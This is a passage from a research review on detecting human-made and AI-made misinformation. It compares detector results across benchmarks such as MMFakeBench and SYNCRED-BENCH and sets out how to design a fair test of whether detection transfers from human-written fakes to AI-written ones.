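| GPT-4V | 65.3 | 67.2 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 51.1 | 37.6 | 61.7 | 49.2 |

Detection rates did not consistently depend on whether a person or an AI made the fake. Open models typically recognised more of the altered Wikipedia sentences than of the fact-checked rumours or the rumours written by ChatGPT. GPT-4V caught fewer than half of the Photoshop edits and fewer than half of the Midjourney pictures. Mismatches between text and image were harder to detect when they were created by editing than when a genuine photo had the wrong caption, probably because an edit may change only one detail.

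The outside knowledge a model can look up seems to matter more for false text. Without it, LLaVA's F1 on false text fell from 37.6 to 18.0. An altered Wikipedia sentence contains a specific error that can be checked against Wikipedia, while a rumour may be about something Wikipedia doesn't cover.

One rumour written by ChatGPT and paired with a generated picture passed all three of LLaVA's checks because Wikipedia had nothing relevant, the picture looked real, and it matched the text.

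Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned HAMMER, a detector originally trained on DGM4. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from MMFakeBench raised its score on that benchmark from 44.1 to 72.4 but lowered its score on DGM4 from 83.2 to 63.2. Developers who want one detector for both kinds of fake probably need to keep the old examples in the training data when they add new ones.

Li and colleagues report that UMFDet reached an F1 of 61.7 on MMFakeBench without being trained on it, but they give the same figure for both the two-class task (real or fake) and the four-class task. That score would match GPT-4V with MMD-Agent on the four-class task but would be well below GPT-4V's 72.8 on the two-class task.

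### Separate checks for text, picture and match

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, assign each of the three checks to a separate agent with its own instructions. In their system, AgentM3D, the text agent runs first. If it finds nothing wrong, the picture agent runs, and if that finds nothing either, a third agent checks whether the text and picture agree. The system stops at the first problem and accepts a post only if it passes all three checks.

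When a planning agent rates a post as difficult, each check produces five answers. A separate model scores each answer on the quality of its reasoning. For the text and picture checks, a critic also scores the answers, using tools that look for faulty logic or image forgery. The system picks the answer with the highest combined score and can stop scoring early if one is clearly ahead.

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the underlying model, accuracy on four classes was:

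| Method | MMFakeBench | Combined benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| MMD-Agent | 59.4% | 43.3% |
| AgentM3D | 62.0% | 48.1% |

Most of the gain over a direct answer comes from dividing the task into separate checks. AgentM3D outscores MMD-Agent by 2.6 points on 1,000 MMFakeBench posts, a gap small enough that chance could explain part of it.

Jiang and colleagues assembled the combined benchmark from fact-checked claims, manipulated Reddit pictures and real-world misleading posts. Most of its fakes are probably human-made, yet it was harder than MMFakeBench, which contains many AI-made fakes. Jiang and colleagues don't report results separately for human-made and AI-made fakes, so it's unclear which kind the separate checks help with more.

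Running several checks in sequence also increases false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly flagged 10 per cent of true posts, independently of the others, only about 73 per cent of true posts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would pass all three.

### Pictures that contain the whole claim

A fake exam notice or bank statement needs no caption, so a detector has no accompanying text to compare it with. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 such images, all made with GPT Image 2. They imitate formats that people tend to trust, including news pages, official notices, chat windows, receipts, charts and exam papers. Some look scanned, photographed from a screen or compressed by repeated sharing. The benchmark also includes 450 real images of similar kinds to measure false alarms.

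When the researchers allowed at most 5 per cent false alarms, 15 vision-language models caught an average of only 10.5 per cent of the generated images. Three open detectors of AI images averaged under 5 per cent and three commercial ones 57.6 per cent. Individual results at the systems' ordinary settings varied widely:

| Judge | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
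| Hive (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 0.09 |
| AI-vs-Real (open detector) | 78.7% | 69.1% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.07 |
| University students, judging individually | 60.2% | 35.8% | 0.24 |

J here measures how well each judge recognises AI origin, not falsehood. AI-vs-Real and Llama flagged more generated images than Hive, but only because they flagged most of the real ones too. The students judged a smaller set of 100 images of each kind.

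When the vision-language models missed a fake, their explanations often cited its credible appearance. They mentioned an orderly layout or template in 66 per cent of cases and the familiar look of an interface or screenshot in 61 per cent. These explanations may not reflect what drove the models' answers, but changing the images' appearance also changed the results. Nine commercial models' detection rates were an average of 11 percentage points lower when the fakes looked like photos of a screen than when they were clean digital images. The models may have attributed visible defects to blur and glare. Hive, however, caught 95 per cent of the screen photographs.

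All the fakes came from one generator, so the results may not apply to others. The benchmark also has no forgeries made by hand in an image editor, so it can't show whether AI-made fake notices are harder to detect than handmade ones.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a generated image can contain a true claim and that a real image can contain a false one, but for simplicity they treat every generated image as untrustworthy evidence. If a school used GPT Image 2 to design a notice about an exam that really had been postponed, the benchmark would count a detector as correct for flagging the notice.

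## What a fair test of transfer must hold fixed

A fair test changes whether people or AI made the fakes and keeps everything else as similar as possible. The AI-made fakes may also cover other topics, be shorter or come from another kind of website. Any of these differences can lower a detector's score even when people wrote every item, and some can also raise it.

The table below includes two designs not yet discussed. Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe (2025), in *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models*, had detectors classify news as real, human-written fake or AI-written fake. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, trained detectors on one collection of posts and tested them on others.

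| Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, in which a model rewrites a human fake | Whether a detector still catches the same claim in new wording | How it handles fakes that have no human original | Chen and Shu's LLMFake |
| Free generation from a short brief | How it handles a model's own style | Whether a lower score comes from the author or from changes to the story | Zhou and colleagues |
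| Stepwise changes to the training mixture | How the training data shape the errors | How it handles generators outside the mixture | Su, Cardie and Nakov |
| All four classes tested separately | Whether it can tell true from false for each kind of author | Which features it uses | Ali and colleagues |
| Three-way label | Which classes it confuses | Whether it would flag true AI-written news | Sabri and colleagues |
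| Restoring the original pixels around an AI edit | Whether it responds to the generated object or the redrawn background | Whether the picture misleads anyone | Nebioglu and colleagues' INP-X |
| Training on one dataset and testing on another | How much it loses on unfamiliar material | Which of the many differences caused the loss | Sharma and Patil |

Researchers can combine these designs. Ali and colleagues, for instance, used matched rewrites and tested all four classes, but they also trained on all four, so they didn't measure forward transfer.

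### Topic, outlet and length

If a detector is trained on human-written celebrity gossip and tested on AI-written health scares, its score may fall because the topic changed. The test can also miss a real drop in performance if the detector recognises retold stories from its training data, so researchers should keep all versions of a story together in either the training set or the test set.

A fair test must also hold the outlet fixed. Mehdiyev's detectors may have missed rewritten fakes because they had learned the house style of partisan websites, which the rewriting removed. They might have missed fakes rewritten by a human editor too, but Mehdiyev's study and Das and Dodge's study both used only models to rewrite articles. If AI-written fakes instead closely imitate the partisan websites, a detector that learned only house style will catch them, and the test won't show that it learned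 nothing about falsehood.

Length can create a performance gap if the human-written fakes in the training data are long and the AI-written ones in the test are short. If both kinds of fake are shorter than the true articles, a detector may catch both by length alone. Texts can be matched for length without losing many of them. *Detecting the Machine*, a benchmark of AI-text detectors, paired each human answer with a machine-written one within 20 per cent of its word count and still kept 99 per cent of the texts in one collection and 95 per cent in the other.

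### Generators, recipes and file formats

A result from a single generator may hold only for that model and its prompts. An old model's repetitive prose may make its fakes easy to catch and hide a gap that would appear with a newer model. Telling a model to avoid detection can create a gap that wouldn't appear in ordinary use.

Studies also differ in how the fakes are made. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024) lists studies in which models added false sentences to real articles, merged a real article with a fake one, or inserted wrong answers to questions. Much of the text in such a fake may be true, so a detector trained on wholly invented human stories could miss it. That detector would probably also miss a human-written fake made the same way.

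For images, the file format can have a similar effect. Suppose the traditional edits in the training set are JPEGs and the AI-made pictures in the test set are PNGs, a format that preserves every pixel. A detector that looks for misaligned JPEG blocks may find none in the PNGs. Or suppose editing software compressed every fake a second time, while the real photos were compressed only once. Double compression would then reveal both kinds of fake and hide any gap between them. Saving every picture with the same program and settings would remove the first problem, and compressing the real photos twice would reduce the second.

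### Whether the labels are still right

A model sometimes softens or corrects a false claim while rewriting it. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of false items and 10 per cent of true ones, regardless of who wrote them. If the model corrects one fifth of the fakes, but researchers still label all of them fake, the measured share of fakes caught is

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.66

The detector appears to lose 14 percentage points on AI-written fakes, although it treats human and AI authors identically. A model that exaggerates the claim could instead make its fakes easier to catch than the originals. The best protection is to have people check each claim without knowing who wrote the item.

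A test that leaves out true AI-written items hides false alarms on them, as happened at first in the 2023 study by Su, Zhuo and colleagues. It can also make a detector look worse than it is, because a test with only fakes, such as LLMFake, can't show whether a drop in detection came with fewer false alarms.

### Sorting news into three classes

Sabri and colleagues combined two existing collections, VLPFN and ISOT, with 425 new fakes by two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. After cleaning, they had 3,703 articles for training and 1,058 for testing. They trained four detectors on these and also prompted Llama and Mistral with one example of each class:

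| Detector | Accuracy on the three classes | Confusion rate between the two kinds of fake |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95% | 5% |
| BERT | 94% | 6% |
| Support vector machine | 91% | 9% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple word-based classifier) | 82% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 75% | 25% |
| Mistral, prompted | 57% | 54% |

The confusion rates are hard to interpret because Sabri and colleagues don't define them, and four of the six equal the detector's overall error rate to the nearest percentage point. The counts for Mistral are clearer. Mistral correctly labelled only 36 of the 327 AI-written fakes, or 11 per cent, and labelled another 254 as human-written fakes. A platform that only wanted to find fakes would count both labels as detections, and by that measure Mistral detected 89 per cent.

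The trained detectors' high scores partly reflect where the articles came from. ISOT supplied about three quarters of the human-written fakes in the test set before cleaning, but none of the AI-written ones. An article that resembled the rest of ISOT was therefore either real or a human-written fake. BERT and RoBERTa got every ISOT article right, but only 89 and 91 per cent of those from VLPFN. The VLPFN scores are better evidence because it is the only one of the three sources that contains all the classes.

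BERT and RoBERTa also detected all 60 new AI-written fakes in the test set. However, the two models that wrote them had written new fakes for the training set too, all with a 150-word limit. Across the whole test set, real articles averaged 477 tokens (words or parts of words), human-written fakes 363 and AI-written fakes 290, so length was another clue.

As in OmniFake, there is no class for true articles written by a model, so the scores don't show how often the detectors would flag such articles as fake. The four trained detectors also learned from both human-made and AI-generated fakes, so this isn't a test of forward transfer.

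### Changing the whole dataset

Sharma and Patil used three collections: MMFakeBench, which mixes human-made and AI-made fakes; MiRAGeNews, which contains AI-generated news posts; and VLDBench, which has 31,339 news articles with images for studying disinformation. They combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of joining the two and three simple classifiers, for a total of 225 detectors per collection. They tested each detector on the other two collections, for 1,350 evaluations in all.

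Each row of the table averages 225 detectors. "Familiar" is the average AUROC of detectors tested on the same collection they were trained on. All AUROCs are multiplied by 100. Macro-precision is the share of items given a label for which that label is correct, averaged over the two labels. The last three columns show the drop in points from the familiar level.

| Training → test | Familiar AUROC | Transfer AUROC | AUROC drop | Macro-precision drop | Accuracy drop |
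|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench → MiRAGeNews | 94.6 | 67.7 | 26.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 |
| MMFakeBench → VLDBench | 68.4 | 56.6 | 11.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| MiRAGeNews → MMFakeBench | 82.9 | 69.3 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| MiRAGeNews → VLDBench | 68.4 | 48.9 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 19.0 |
| VLDBench → MMFakeBench | 82.9 | 54.7 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| VLDBench → MiRAGeNews | 94.6 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |

Performance fell in every direction, but the size of the drop is misleading on its own. The smallest drop, from MMFakeBench to VLDBench, left an AUROC of only 56.6. Even detectors trained on VLDBench did poorly there, so there was little room for a drop. The drop from MMFakeBench to MiRAGeNews was more than twice as large, yet it left a higher AUROC. A transfer study should therefore report the drop, the score after transfer, and the score of a detector trained on the target material.

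Accuracy was even worse than the AUROCs suggest. Labelling every MMFakeBench post fake would be right about 70 per cent of the time, but the detectors trained on the other two collections averaged 55 and 49 per cent.

These drops can't be attributed to AI authorship, because topic, format and the meaning of "fake" changed along with the dataset. One result does suggest that provenance played a part. When Sharma and Patil removed the pictures from MiRAGeNews, the AUROC of detectors trained on that collection fell by 17 points, but removing the text lowered it by only 3. These detectors may have learned mainly to recognise generated pictures, which would explain why they did no better than guessing on VLDBench.

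The detectors were also fairly limited. Sharma and Patil trained only the final classifiers, not the encoders. The text encoders read at most 64 tokens, so they would have missed most of a full-length VLDBench article.

### New generators and new domains

In *Detecting the Machine*, the detectors' performance generally dropped less with a new generator than with a new domain, meaning a different set of questions. None performed well when both changed at once.

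This bears only indirectly on fake news. The detectors classified answers by author, and their training data already included plenty of ChatGPT's writing. Forward transfer goes from human writing to a model's, which may be a much bigger change than going from one model to another. A new generator could also write in a familiar style but invent different kinds of falsehood, which a test of authorship would not reveal.

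The two "domains" also overlap. About 69 per cent of the questions in the first collection came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the second collection came entirely from that forum. The drop may therefore be due as much to how the researchers prepared the collections as to their subject matter. For the second collection, they limited Mistral's answers to 150 tokens, which probably cut some off mid-sentence.

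Even so, the pattern agrees with Su, Cardie and Nakov's results, in which changing the dataset hurt fake-news detectors more than changing the author did. A test that changes both the topic and the author probably measures the effect of the topic more than that of the author.

### How much misinformation is AI-made

A detector's overall score also depends on what share of the fakes in the test are AI-made. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) found that 205 of 1,486 articles from its fact-checking network in November 2025, or 14 per cent, dealt with AI-generated content (EDMO, 2025). The share reached a then-record 16 per cent in December (252 of 1,605; EDMO, 2026) and was 15 per cent in September 2026 (235 of 1,525), according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

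ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), from the maker of an image-checking tool, gives a different share, 31 per cent of 2,189 fact-checked claims worldwide between January and April 2026. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that suspected AI use rose from four of its fact checks in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025, but does not give the total number of fact checks.

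Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so none of these figures measures the share of AI-made fakes on a platform. The figures probably also miss a lot of AI-written text. Fact-checkers can sometimes show that a video is AI-generated, but they can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote a false paragraph.

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, looked beyond professional fact-checks to posts on X that users had marked as misleading. They had a vision-language model classify how each post used its image. Images that gave a slanted view of the truth were the most common type, and many posts paired an image with the wrong event or person. AI-generated images were about as common as forged ones, such as fake documents. Two of the researchers checked the model's labels and found about 79 per cent were right, so the ranking is approximate.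 But it suggests that a test made up mostly of AI-generated images would leave out much of what misleads people on X.

To see how the mix affects accuracy, let a be the share of fakes that are AI-made and b the share of true items that are AI-made. If half of all items are fake,

accuracy = ½[(1 − a)HF + a·MF] + ½[(1 − b)HR + b·MR]

where HF, MF, HR and MR are the class accuracies. Take two invented detectors:

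| Detector | HF | MF | HR | MR | J, human-made | J, AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 45% | 90% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| B | 75% | 95% | 90% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Detector A misses more than half of the AI-made fakes. Detector B catches nearly all of them, but it also flags most true AI-made items. Their overall accuracy depends on the mix:

| AI-made share of fakes (a) | AI-made share of true items (b) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
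|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| 31% | 10% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 77.5% | 70.0% |

Detector A is better at separating true from false for both kinds of author. But B has the higher accuracy when 31 per cent of fakes and only 10 per cent of true items are AI-made, and it leads by 10 points in the third row, which resembles a benchmark with no true AI-made items. With EDMO's share of about 15 per cent, A is ahead, but its overall accuracy barely reflects its weakness on AI-made fakes. Researchers can keep their results from depending on the mix of items by reporting accuracy for each of the four classes, so that a platform can apply its own shares.

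### A test that could decide the question

No study described so far meets all of these conditions. For text, a test that did could work like this:

1. Fact-checkers collect 1,000 true and 1,000 false stories on several topics, all newer than the detectors' training data, and summarise each in a short brief.
2. A person writes an article from each brief, and so does each of several current models. All of them get the same instructions about length, format and style.
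3. Reviewers who don't know the author check that each article still makes the claim in its brief. If one version fails, the researchers drop every version of that story.
4. Developers train detectors only on human-written articles about other stories, and use human-written articles to set the threshold as well.
5. The researchers report the share flagged in each of the four classes, separately for every generator and topic.

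With 1,000 articles in each class, a J of around 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 0.03. The three positions predict different results, for example:

| Position | HF flagged | HR flagged | MF flagged | MR flagged | J, human-written | J, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection carries over | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AI-written fakes escape | 80% | 10% | 35% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
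| Detectors recognise the writer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.05 |

A detector might also flag only 10 per cent of both the true and the false AI-written articles. It would then miss most AI-written fakes, but the cause could be either machine authorship or a calm style that people can use too. To find out which, researchers could have people and models rewrite the same true and false articles in a neutral tone. If the detector missed the human rewrites of the false articles just as often, authorship wouldn't be the cause.

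The test also needs a second group of detectors trained on all four classes. If they also have a low J on AI-written news, the false stories are hard to recognise from the text, and the low score of the human-trained detectors isn't a failure of transfer.

For pictures, a person using ordinary editing tools and a generative model would each make the same misleading change to the same photograph, and the same program would save both results. Each would also make harmless changes, such as removing a stray cable from the background, as the counterpart of true AI-written articles. The researchers would then run the detector on each AI edit twice, once as the model produced it and once with the original pixels restored outside the edited area.
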